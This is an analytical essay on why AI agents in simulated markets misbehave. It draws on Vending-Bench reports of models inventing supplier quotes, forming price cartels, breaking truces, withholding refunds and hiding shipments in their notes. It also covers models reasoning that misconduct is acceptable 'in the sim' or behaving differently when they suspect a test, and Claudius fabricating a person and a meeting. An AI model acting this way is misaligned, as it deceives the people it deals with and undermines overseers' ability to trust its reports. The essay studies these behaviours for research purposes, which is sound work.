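Opus 5 followed in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it made up rival bids, proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices, and broke 11 truces, compared with 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 for Kimi K3. Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655.

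TechRepublic also wrongly attributes Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 to the competitive simulation. Andon Labs' leaderboard lists $11,181.87 as the model's average when it ran a machine alone, so it did not earn its record by breaking truces. In the Arena, Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, as TechFeed reports, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at about $7,400. GPT-5.6 Sol won even though it paid far more in refunds.

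In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and refused every time, whereas Opus 5 had taken part in cartels in all six of its Arena games. But Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. In one run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00, but the supplier refused. Thirteen steps later, it told another supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price.

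Models often recall prices incorrectly, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up. The second condition is strong evidence of lying, but the first is weaker because a model can fail to use a number that is in its input.

Some cases meet both conditions. On day 200 of another run, Opus 5.5 worked out "benchmark" prices by assuming it had been paying 1.2 times the benchmark. It set its targets at 0.95 times the benchmark, then told a new supplier that the previous distributor had charged it roughly those amounts. Every quoted price should therefore be about 79% of the real one (0.95 / 1.2). Andon Labs found that they all fell between 78% and 80%, so Opus 5.5 must have used the true prices to construct the false ones.

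### Explaining one thing rather than another

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel discussed a well-known story about the bank robber Willie Sutton in *Forms of Explanation* (1981). A priest visits Sutton in prison and asks why he robs banks. Sutton says he does it because that's where the money is. The priest wants to know why Sutton robs rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explains why he robs banks rather than, say, grocery shops. Garfinkel argued that an explanation tells us why one thing happened rather than another, and that it may be useless if we had a different alternative in mind.

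"Why do these models fix prices?" is ambiguous in the same way.

| What happened | Rather than | Mostly the same in both cases | Where to look for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 joined cartels in the Arena | running a machine with no cartel, as it did alone | the network and the aim of making money | the presence of competitors |
| Opus 5 joined cartels | refusing, as Opus 5.5 did | the aim, the role and the kind of market | the two networks, and so their training |
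| Fable 5 proposed a cartel late in a run | ruling it out, as it had earlier in that run | the network, the aim and the role | what had happened since, and chance |
| Fable 5 described a pricing agreement as "market stabilization" | calling it price-fixing | the whole text up to that point | the computation of those tokens |

Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were both instructed to maximise the balance, so that instruction cannot by itself explain why Opus 5 colluded and Opus 5.5 did not. It may still have been necessary for the collusion. The comparison is also imperfect because the two models faced different rivals.

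In the third comparison, Fable 5 first wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a deal to a competitor because both were losing money in a price war, and noted that the deal could pass as market stabilization "with plausible deniability". Its weights had not changed in between. The intervening price war explains the change better than a list of the model's features would, although the features might show how the price war came to outweigh the earlier objection.

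### Four explanations and what each predicts

The misconduct could result from the instruction, from the seller's role as the model learned it from text, from training that rewards results, or from the model's belief that nothing in the simulation is real. These four explanations come up repeatedly, and all could be partly right. To separate them, a researcher would change one thing at a time and compare many runs.

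| Explanation | What to change | What should happen if it is right | What to measure inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | ask for a well-run, honest shop instead of the highest balance | much less misconduct | whether patching in the activations at the instruction from one version changes the chance of a false quote in the other |
| Role learned from text | keep the payoffs, but present them as an abstract game with no shop | fewer invented quotes and less talk of market stability | whether a shopkeeper vector, made from text without any deception, increases deception |
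| Training for results | train two copies of a model alike, but penalise false claims in only one | the penalised copy lies less under the same prompt | which features differ between the copies, and whether changing them transfers the habit |
| Belief in a simulation | give the model convincing evidence that the people are real | less misconduct if the belief excuses it, more if fear of being tested restrains it | separate features for "this is a test" and "nobody real is affected", steered one at a time |

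The instruction is the easiest to test, because anyone running the simulation can rewrite it. The published system prompt sets a high balance as the goal but doesn't tell the model to lie. GPT-6 Astra earned more than any other model, and Andon Labs says it never lied, so a model can follow the instruction successfully without deception. The instruction can therefore explain the misconduct only if some models treat the phrase "solely on your bank account balance" as permission to ignore everything else.

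TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour of every model tested. That benchmark tested whether managers bullied subordinates, not how models run shops, but it suggests that adding one sentence to the shop prompt could change behaviour a lot. Patching could measure how strongly a particular network weighs each part of the prompt, which we can't learn from the text alone.

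The shopkeeper role might explain the misconduct because such behavior is familiar from human writing. People invent rival quotes in novels, memoirs and presumably many business emails, so the text that models learn to predict includes examples of how shopkeepers get discounts. This would help explain the form the lies take. When Opus 5.5 was trying to get cheaper soda, it wrote a plausible trader's email instead of, for instance, threatening the supplier.

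The shopkeeper's role is less useful for explaining why only some models lie. GPT-5.5 ran the same kind of shop and cited real prices to suppliers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also playing a shopkeeper, refused to collude, saying that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". Text contains both honest and crooked shopkeepers, so something other than the role has to determine which kind a model imitates.

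Fable 5 lied and colluded but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, which we would not expect from its role alone. Andon Labs suggests, speculatively, that the difference depends on how easily someone could detect the conduct rather than how much harm it does. Quiet price coordination is harder to spot than outright fraud. If so, training that penalises only visible misconduct would be a plausible cause. But the role could also explain part of the difference, because people who write about business are often more tolerant of a bluff about prices than of a false insurance claim.

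Andon Labs favours the explanation that models misbehave if their training rewarded it, and rationalise the misbehaviour because they avoid thinking of themselves as bad. Most of the rewards and penalties used to train these models are not public, so outsiders cannot check this directly. Differences between models given the same task do point to training, but the order of the Claude results gives the explanation only limited support. Misconduct fell with Opus 4.8 and rose with Fable 5 and Opus 5, and then Opus 5.5 did not collude. If rewards for results are responsible, they must have varied between models, or other parts of training must sometimes have offset them.

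### When the model thinks it is being tested

If a model believes the shop is simulated, it could misbehave more because misconduct seems harmless, or less because it expects someone to be watching.

Andon Labs found both patterns in the models' written reasoning. Fable 5 considered withholding payment from customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 considered whether other agents might report it for collusion, then coordinated prices after deciding that this was "allowed in this sim". Another time, it declined because colluding was risky and "probably against the rules". Andon Labs concludes that Opus 4.8 seemed to behave well out of fear of consequences rather than for ethical reasons.

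新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a November article from a Chinese technology outlet, relays Andon Labs' account of a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, which took the suspicion further. The model recalled a research paper about the benchmark, including that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came twelfth. Fable 5.2's belief that it was being tested went along with timid trading, which is very different from Fable 5's attitude that nobody real would lose anything.

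These examples come from the models' written reasoning, and a model's stated reason may not be what caused its choice. Fable 5 might have skipped payments even if it had never mentioned the simulation. To find out, a researcher would have to change the model's belief that it is in a simulation and see whether its behavior changes.

Anthropic has done something similar in safety tests. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports internal representations related to whether a situation is fake or a test. When Anthropic suppressed some of these representations, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This is causal evidence that awareness of a test can restrain a model. But the result may not carry over to Vending-Bench, because a safety test usually presents one suspicious temptation, while Vending-Bench involves thousands of ordinary decisions. Suppressing the same representations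 in Fable 5 might make it more honest, if its main justification for misbehaving was that the customers weren't real.

The researcher would therefore want separate vectors for being tested and for having no real people affected. They could get these by writing four sets of scenarios, one for each combination of the two properties. For example, a company's training exercise with live customers is a test that affects real people, while an unwatched video game is not a test and affects no real people. Steering each model with one vector at a time would show which belief changes its behavior.

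Another possible change is to let the model run a real shop. Anthropic set up Project Vend partly to see how results from the simulation would carry over. But a real shop also has different customers, suppliers and rules, so if the model behaved differently there, that wouldn't show that its belief was the cause.

People also disagree about whether this conduct is wrong in a simulation. An honest person can lie in the board game Diplomacy, where deception is part of the game, and a model that correctly judges Vending-Bench to be a game might be doing the same. No real supplier loses money when Opus 5.5 invents a quote. A critic can answer that a model with firm principles would run an honest shop anyway, particularly since it might one day mistake a real shop for a simulation. Fable 5's reasoning gives the critic some support, because the model called price-fixing wrong even in a simulation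 and later pursued it.

### How competition can select for deception

*Moloch's Bargain* (2025), by Batu El and James Zou, gives experimental evidence that rewarding sales can produce dishonest selling. El and Zou had small language models write sales pitches and had another language model play customers choosing between them. They then trained the small models on the customers' choices. In the result they highlight, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Deception increased even though the models had instructions to be truthful.

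Nobody has to want deception for this to happen. Suppose a model writes a deceptive pitch a fraction $q$ of the time, and customers who see one deceptive and one honest pitch choose the deceptive one with probability $w$. If the researchers pair pitches at random and train the model to imitate the winners exactly, its new rate of deception will be

$$q' = q^2 + 2q(1-q)w = q + q(1-q)(2w-1).$$

The term $q^2$ covers pairs in which both pitches are deceptive, so a deceptive pitch must win, and the next term covers mixed pairs. With $q = 0.20$ and $w = 0.60$, the rate rises to 23% after one round, 27% after two and 64% after ten. If customers were indifferent ($w = 0.5$), the rate would stay at 20%.

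This calculation is much simpler than real training, and it includes no attention heads or features. Any network that learns to imitate its successful pitches will drift towards deception as long as customers prefer deceptive pitches. The competition therefore explains why the trained model deceives more than the untrained one, regardless of the network's internals.

The calculation can't show how the trained model deceives. It might have learned to exaggerate a product's qualities, to stop checking its claims against the product description, or to work out what a given customer wants to hear. Each of these could raise sales by the same amount, but they would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. A model that had stopped checking its claims might also make mistakes in its accounts, while one that worked out what each customer wanted to hear would probably keep accurate books. Comparing the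 model's internals before and after training could distinguish these possibilities and show whether removing the new habit would also remove the gain in sales.

Selection explains the disposition only to the extent that the training resembled the market. El and Zou used language models as customers, but real customers might notice the deception and stop buying, which would bring $w$ below 0.5 and make deception rarer each round. Vending-Bench does not train the models it tests, so it can bring out a disposition but cannot have created one. If Opus 5 learned to invent quotes because doing so had been rewarded, it learned this in earlier training.

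### From one prediction to a year of decisions

If Anthropic traced the circuit behind the "$1.00" in Opus 5.5's false quote for soda, it would probably find that the circuit copies the number from the discount request thirteen steps earlier. That explanation could be correct and still fail to explain the lie, because an honest email could also have included the figure, for example as the price Opus 5.5 was hoping for. The lie is the claim that its current supplier *charges* $1.00. Even a circuit for the word "charges" would not show why Opus 5.5 decided to contact a second supplier, or whether it would do the same next month.

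Aghzal and colleagues (2026) raise the problem of using circuits traced within a single prediction to explain long sequences of actions. In Vending-Bench 2, a model outputs an average of 60 to 100 million tokens over a year of running the simulated shop. Even a perfect circuit diagram for each token would not explain how lying became the shop's policy.

Small tendencies also add up over a year. If a model has a 1% chance of lying in each email to a supplier and sends 200 of them, the chance of at least one lie is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. With a 0.1% chance per email, it is about 18%. These figures treat the emails as independent, which they are not, since a model that has lied once may have to lie again to stay consistent. Over the year, the first model would look much less honest than the second, but in any single email both would almost certainly tell the truth. A circuit that reproduces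 a model's usual behaviour fairly well could therefore easily fail to capture the difference.

Much of what links a model's behavior in January to its behavior in December also lies outside its activations. A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once. When that space fills up, the software compacts the older text, and the model relies on its notes for the rest. Andon Labs suspects that this is why Opus 4.8 did worse with more reasoning, since the extra tokens led to more than twice as many compactions. The connection may differ for other models. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which tested models on the original benchmark, found no clear relation between when the available space filled up and when runs failed. Those runs went wrong in other ways, such as forgotten orders, misread delivery schedules and long digressions from which the models rarely recovered.

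Notes can also preserve misconduct. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from its suppliers. After that, it could have kept hiding them just by reading and following the policy, without any lasting disposition to cheat. A researcher could test this by copying the run several times and deleting that line from the notes in half of the copies. If the hiding stopped, then the notes sustained the policy, and the internals to study would be those at the moment when Grok wrote it down. If Grok kept hiding shipments and soon wrote the line again, there would have to be a more stable cause, either in the network or in the rest of its situation.

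Merrill and Srivastava's method for finding turning points, which restarts a model from successive points in its reasoning, could also help. A researcher would save the whole shop simulation at several points, restart it 50 times from each, and count how many runs end with a cartel. If the share jumps from 10% to 60% between two points, something that happened between them made the cartel much more likely, and the researcher could then focus patching on the messages from that period instead of the whole year.

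This would be expensive. Andon Labs says a year of Vending-Bench 2 with Opus 5.5 costs $476. Restarting it 50 times after each of 3,000 messages, with half a year left on average, would cost about $36 million. Restarting it 50 times at the end of each of the first eleven months would cost about $130,000, and the researcher could then restart it at shorter intervals within the month where the share jumped. Stopping each restarted run as soon as a cartel forms would save more.

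A less demanding approach is to record a few numbers at each step of the run, such as how strongly the features for secrecy or for being tested respond. If the secrecy features grew stronger for several days before the first false quote, that would suggest a gradual change rather than a sudden decision. The researcher would still have to steer those features to show that they contributed to the false quote, since they might only reflect the suppliers' own evasive emails.

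Outsiders cannot try these methods on Claude or GPT models because the companies do not release the weights. They could use models with public weights, such as GLM-5.3, which earned about $8,200 on the benchmark, or Kimi K3, which competed against Opus 5 in the Arena. They would first have to measure how often those models misbehave. Kimi K3 broke only one truce in the games where Opus 5 broke 11, so researchers may find few examples of cheating in it, but it would be a good model for studying why an agent keeps an agreement when breaking it would be profitable.

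## How much changes when the rules and the other agents change but the network does not?

Researchers can learn something about a model's behavior without looking inside the network, by keeping the weights fixed, changing the rules, the procedures or the other agents, and seeing how much the behavior changes. If it changes a lot, much of the explanation lies outside the network. Researchers can only tell which change made the difference if they change one thing at a time, which did not happen in Project Vend, where Claude ran a real shop.

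### An office shop with and without procedures

For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout iPad. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. Its prompt included an instruction to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

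Anthropic reported in June 2025 that the shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for other metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. When an employee questioned the 25% staff discount because nearly every customer was staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

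On 31 March, Claudius also began to describe itself as a person. It made up a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee there said that no such person existed, Claudius claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it could not wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. After it noticed the date, it recorded in its notes a meeting that never took place, in which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. It then went back to running the shop.

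The same weights produced this episode and the ordinary days before and after it. The prompt had described Claudius as "a digital agent" all along, so the assigned role doesn't explain the episode either. The accumulating text, which included Claudius's own false statements, did change, as did the random choice of tokens. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode.

The second phase went much better. By December 2025, Anthropic reported that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared. But a lot had changed at once:

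- Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7.
- Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering.
- It had to research the price and delivery time of a requested product before answering.
- A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, and a third, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods.
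- Customers had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

Anthropic kept adjusting the setup, with no clear boundary between the phases, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the newer models. A few effects are easier to isolate. A shop that takes payment before ordering a special item will not be left with an unpaid bill for it, whichever model runs the shop. Showing Claudius the cost of its stock helps only if the model uses that information, but this requires no new ability, because even a good shopkeeper would struggle to price items above cost without knowing the cost. Anthropic counts the compulsory research among its most effective changes and says it led to higher prices and longer, more realistic delivery times, but gives no figures for this change alone.

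After Seymour arrived as chief executive, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up the whole price of an item, while a discount gives up only part. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of Seymour. Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, and on some nights the two exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Clothius was more useful, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division of work.

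A cleaner experiment would run four shops, with the old and new models each working under the old and new setups. Any improvement Sonnet 3.7 showed under the new setup would then be due to the setup alone. Anthropic let reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* try the setups from both phases, but it published no comparison.

### A job title that halved deference

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis, controls much better what changes. It adapts a 1972 experiment on whether people give way to partners of higher status. Two models read the same film review and each rate how positive it is, from 0 to 1. They then learn their own and their partner's status, see both ratings and can revise their own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's.

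He used GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo, and treated GPT-4.1-nano as the stronger model. The percentages show how often each one deferred.

| Pair (first and second model) | Status | First deferred | Second deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano and a copy of itself | first senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and a copy of itself | equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | first senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
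| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | first junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | none given | 75.8% | 75.4% |

In the top row, two copies of one network differ by 35 percentage points because one is the "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee". When GPT-4.1-nano worked with the weaker model, it deferred 39 points less often if it was made the senior partner, but making it the junior partner had almost no effect. GPT-3.5-turbo deferred about equally often whatever its status.

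Barkett suggests that differences in ability override status, and that the models have some implicit sense of which is more capable. The table gives little support for this. At equal status, the stronger model gave way to the weaker one about as often as the weaker one gave way to it, and much more often than it gave way to a copy of itself.

The copies may have deferred less often than the mixed pair because two copies of a model will often give the same first rating, and a model that already agrees with its partner cannot move towards it. If the copies agreed at the start in 40% of trials, for example, then deferring in 42.5% of all trials would mean deferring in about 71% of those with a disagreement, close to the 75.7% for the mixed pair. Initial agreement cannot explain the effect of status, because the models gave their first ratings before they learned anyone's status.

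"Status" may not be the right word for what Barkett varied. In a pilot, he described the partners' credentials and expertise, and the two models' rates of deference differed by only 6 points, which could be chance (p = 0.23). The large effects appeared after he rewrote the prompts to state whose judgment takes precedence. Barkett concludes that the models were following an instruction rather than responding to prestige as people do. If so, the experiment shows the effect of a rule about who decides, which is closer to formal authority than to social status.

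The thesis is also inconsistent about its sample size, giving 50 trials per condition in the methods section and about 498 in the results. With 50 trials, the 39-point drop would still be far too large to attribute to chance, but chance could explain the smaller differences.

### A ban on collusion and fines for it

Models in Vending-Bench formed cartels by email. Language models can also collude without exchanging messages, by watching what their competitors produce. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules could prevent this in a *Cournot market*, where firms choose how much to produce and the total output determines the price.

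The temptation is easiest to see with numbers from the earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues that they set out to replicate. Two firms can both make products A and B. The first makes A for \$40 a unit and B for \$50, and the second has these costs the other way round. If the firms make $Q$ units of a product between them, its price is

$$P = 100 - \frac{Q}{2}.$$

If each firm does the best it can given the other's output, it makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about \$63, and each firm earns about \$1,444 a round. If they instead divide the market, with each making only its cheaper product, 60 units of it, the price rises to \$70 and each firm earns \$1,800, at the customers' expense. As with the competing vending machines, either firm could gain by cheating. Making 20 units of its rival's product would earn it an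 extra \$200 in the short run.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran this kind of market under three regimes. In all three, they instructed each firm in the prompt to maximise its long-run profit.

- With *no rules*, the prompt contained nothing about collusion.
- With a *written ban*, it prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firm's decisions. Nothing happened to firms that broke the ban.
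- With *monitoring and fines*, an ordinary computer program looked for signs of collusion in the market data. It issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of \$200. As a last resort it suspended a firm by setting its output to zero. Firms could regain good standing, and each round's prompt showed every firm's current status.

Fines deter a firm that cares only about profit if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from colluding. With $p$ for the chance of a penalty, $S$ for its size and $\Delta\pi$ for the gain, the condition is

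$$pS \ge \Delta\pi.$$

In the example, each firm gains \$356 a round by dividing the market. A 35% fine on \$1,800 is \$630, so collusion stops paying once the chance of a fine exceeds about 57%. If the fine takes the whole profit, a 20% chance is enough.

The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against a copy of itself and against each of the others. They scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how much more the firms specialised in and dominated a product than in the competitive outcome. The complete division of the market in the example would score 4.

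| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with a score of 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | \$79,829 | \$76,711 | \$66,815 |

On average, the ban had almost no effect. Monitoring and fines reduced the score for all six pairs of models, by between 0.86 and 1.73 points. Without rules, the most and least collusive pairs differed by 0.80 points, so monitoring and fines mattered more in this market than the choice of model. In Project Deal, by contrast, the model affected prices, but the owners' instructions about bargaining style had no detectable effect.

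The third regime changed several things at once, so the result does not show that the fines caused the improvement. Its notices also included advice to "diversify across commodities" and a count of each firm's progress towards relief, whereas the ban mostly listed what firms must not do. Models may have followed the advice without weighing the fines. A researcher could separate the two by running the market once with notices and advice but no fines, and once with fines but no advice.

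The measure of success is also weak, because the researchers scored collusion on specialisation and concentration, the same two things the monitoring program looked for. A firm that learned to stay just inside the limits would look less collusive even if it still restricted output to keep prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds. The lower profits don't prove that the firms colluded less either, since the program issued 427 fines in the 90 runs, and fines reduce profits whether or not prices fall.

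Their broader conclusion, that declared prohibitions do not reliably bind models under pressure to optimise, therefore needs some qualification. They tested only one ban, placed beside an instruction to maximise profit, on small and fast models. The ban may also have affected models differently. With the ban in place, the average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did, although with 15 runs per pair either change could be due to chance.

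### How 24 agents settle on a letter

Researchers wrote the rules of the Cournot market, but groups of models can also develop a shared rule on their own. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* using the *naming game*, a standard model of how conventions form.

A group consists of 24 copies of one language model. At each step, a program picks two of them at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt contains its last five interactions, including the letters it and its partner chose. The prompt describes a game with one other player, so the agents do not know they belong to a group, and they are not rewarded for agreeing as a group.

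Matches are rare at first. Suppose two agents both happen to choose K. Each remembers that K succeeded and will probably choose it again. When one of them next meets an agent that chose R, they fail to match, but the other agent has now seen K and may try it. Each agent that adopts K makes the next match on K more likely. Several letters remain common for a while, then one becomes more common than the others until the whole group uses it.

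This happened with all four models that Ashery and colleagues tested. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agreed on a letter by about round 15, while Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 and groups choosing from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

The winning letter varied from run to run, but some letters won more often than others. This was true even for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, which showed no significant preference among the ten letters when they had no memory of earlier interactions. (The program shuffled the list each time, so its order cannot be the reason.)

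### Why neutral agents make a biased group

Ashery and colleagues traced this group bias in a simpler game with only two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. After one interaction, it usually kept its letter if that had matched its partner's and switched to its partner's letter if not. Averaged over the four possible memories of that interaction, its choices were still balanced between the two letters.

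The imbalance appeared in the third interaction. The table compares histories that are identical except that M and Q are swapped. An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same percentage in both columns.

| Previous two interactions | Letter in question | Chance of choosing it if it is M | Chance of choosing it if it is Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| two mismatches | the one its latest partner chose | 84.8% | 45.1% |
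| a match, then a mismatch | the one its latest partner chose | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| a mismatch, then a match | the one that just matched | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| two matches on one letter | the one that matched | 99.9% | 98.9% |

Every row favours M, the first by a wide margin. An agent that has failed twice and just saw its partner choose M usually switches to M. With the letters reversed, it switches to Q less than half the time. If the agents are all equally experienced, these eight histories are about equally likely at this stage, so an agent's chance of choosing M in its third interaction is the average over them, 56.3%.

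A small lean can then grow, because agents that choose M make it more common in everyone else's memory. A simplified calculation shows how quickly. Let $x$ be the share of agents using M. After a mismatch, an agent that used Q switches to M with probability $a$, and an agent that used M switches to Q with probability $b$. If the agents meet at random and otherwise keep their letter, the share in the next round is

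$$x' = x + x(1-x)(a-b).$$

With $a = 0.85$ and $b = 0.45$, roughly the figures from the first row, a group that starts at 50% reaches 60% after one round, 90% after five and 99% after ten. The calculation exaggerates the speed, because real agents have longer memories and the gap is this large only after two mismatches. It still shows how a group can become strongly biased even though every member's first choice is unbiased.

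### Reduction to agents

Individual agents have the bias too, although Ashery and colleagues say that the group's bias is "not easily deducible from analyzing isolated agents". The table above comes from one agent at a time, each responding to a given history, and it already shows the bias. The agents look neutral only when tested with an empty memory, which means that only their opening move is unbiased.

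A researcher could also simulate the whole group without having any language models interact. With two letters, each interaction has four possible records, so there are 1,365 possible memories of up to five interactions. The researcher could measure how often a single agent chooses M after each memory, then combine those frequencies with a rule for random pairing. This simulation would ignore the round number, which the prompt also includes. If the simulated groups favoured M as often as the real ones, the group result would follow from how each agent responds and how the agents are paired.

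That would be a reduction to agents, not circuits. The list would include how often an agent switches to M (84.8% of the time), but not which attention heads or features make it switch.

Social scientists argued about similar reductions for people long before language models existed. *Methodological individualists* hold that any explanation of a social outcome must refer to what individuals do and why. *Holists* think some social facts explain things in their own right. Émile Durkheim, the best-known early holist, pointed to collective regularities such as language and law, which exist before a person is born and constrain what that person can do.

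The sociologist James Coleman, an individualist, included both levels in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). One of his examples is Max Weber's claim that Protestant religion encouraged capitalism. Coleman thought that an explanation had to show how the religion gave individual believers certain values, how those values affected their economic behaviour, and how the behaviour of many people combined into a new economic system. His scheme also fits the experiments with models.

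| Step | Naming game | Market with monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Group conditions shape the agent's situation | random pairing fills its memory with matches and mismatches | the monitoring program adds a notice and may take part of its profit |
| The agent acts | it chooses a letter | it chooses how much to produce |
| Actions combine into a group outcome | one letter becomes common and takes over | quantities determine prices and market shares |

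Mechanistic interpretability can explain the middle row. The other two rows describe the rules of the game and the pattern of interaction, which studying a single network would not reveal.

### Calls for a sociology of artificial agents

Several researchers have argued that groups of models need their own science. *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (Bülbül, 2026) uses the naming game as its main evidence. Bülbül proposes the term "artificial social fact" for a collective pattern that arises from repeated interactions among artificial agents, cannot be reduced to the behaviour of any single agent, and then shapes the behaviour of others. He warns against concluding that the agents form a society or have human qualities.

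A convention about letters fits this definition, but an individualist can accept that. No single agent's behaviour amounts to a convention, just as no single player's moves amount to a game of chess. The convention may still be nothing more than all the agents, their responses and their meetings.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, make the stronger claim that the biases in the naming game are "untraceable to individual agents". This is wrong for the two-letter game, where Ashery and colleagues did trace them. Lee and colleagues also say that the study involved only two competing conventions, although its main experiments used ten. They define a society as having shared rules, autonomy, members with their own objectives, and enough scale and complexity to produce patterns that are irreducible to the members. They think no existing system meets all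 four conditions. But by including irreducibility in the definition, they assume what an individualist would dispute.

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that neither the agents nor their environment can fully explain collective behaviour in isolation. They call for a "sociology of machines", but their formal definition of an interacting system would fit Coleman's approach well. Each agent has a function that turns the information it receives into a new internal state, and an exchange function determines what information each agent receives next. Group behaviour results from running these functions together.

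The individualist has a good reply to the claim that group behaviour is irreducible, but there is better evidence for the more modest claim that a group's arrangement can explain differences that its members cannot. *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* reports simulations in which agents discussed politics, chose whom to interact with, and split into opposing camps. When the researchers replaced the network the agents had formed with a random or static one, opinions from one camp came to dominate.

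A few stubborn members can also overturn a convention. Ashery and colleagues let a group settle on one letter, then introduced agents that always chose the other. For Llama 3, one stubborn agent in a group of 48 was enough to overturn the weaker convention. For Llama 2, overturning the stronger one took about two-thirds of the group. Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker convention without any stubborn agents. The number of stubborn agents needed therefore depends on the network as well as the group.

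Holists can also point out that the four models all form conventions even though they respond differently. The much simpler agents in the theoretical naming game form conventions too, and they only keep lists of words and, after a success, delete every word except the one that worked. Ashery and colleagues found that this theory captured how agreement grew among the language models. A group comes to agree on some letter because agents meet at random, tend to repeat what worked and pick up what their partners use. The details of Llama 3.1's responses explain why that letter is usually M.

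### Rules that arrive as text

The mechanists' point about Project Deal, that rules affect a model only through the text it reads, also applies to titles, bans and fines. Two equations make it precise. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights, $x_t$ for the text that the model reads at step $t$, $a_t$ for its action and $b_t$ for the actions of the other agents:

$$a_t \sim f_\theta(x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = g(x_t, a_t, b_t)$$

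The function $f_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model's possible actions, and $g$ stands for the rules and procedures that turn everyone's actions into the next input. Raising a fine changes $g$, and telling a model that it is the senior partner changes its input $x_t$, but neither changes the network's weights $\theta$.

A mechanist who fully understood $f_\theta$ could predict the model's response to any notice. But the notice in round 20 of the Cournot market depends on a monitoring program, a schedule of fines and the other firm's decisions in the previous nineteen rounds, so predicting the whole run also requires $g$ and an account of the other firm.

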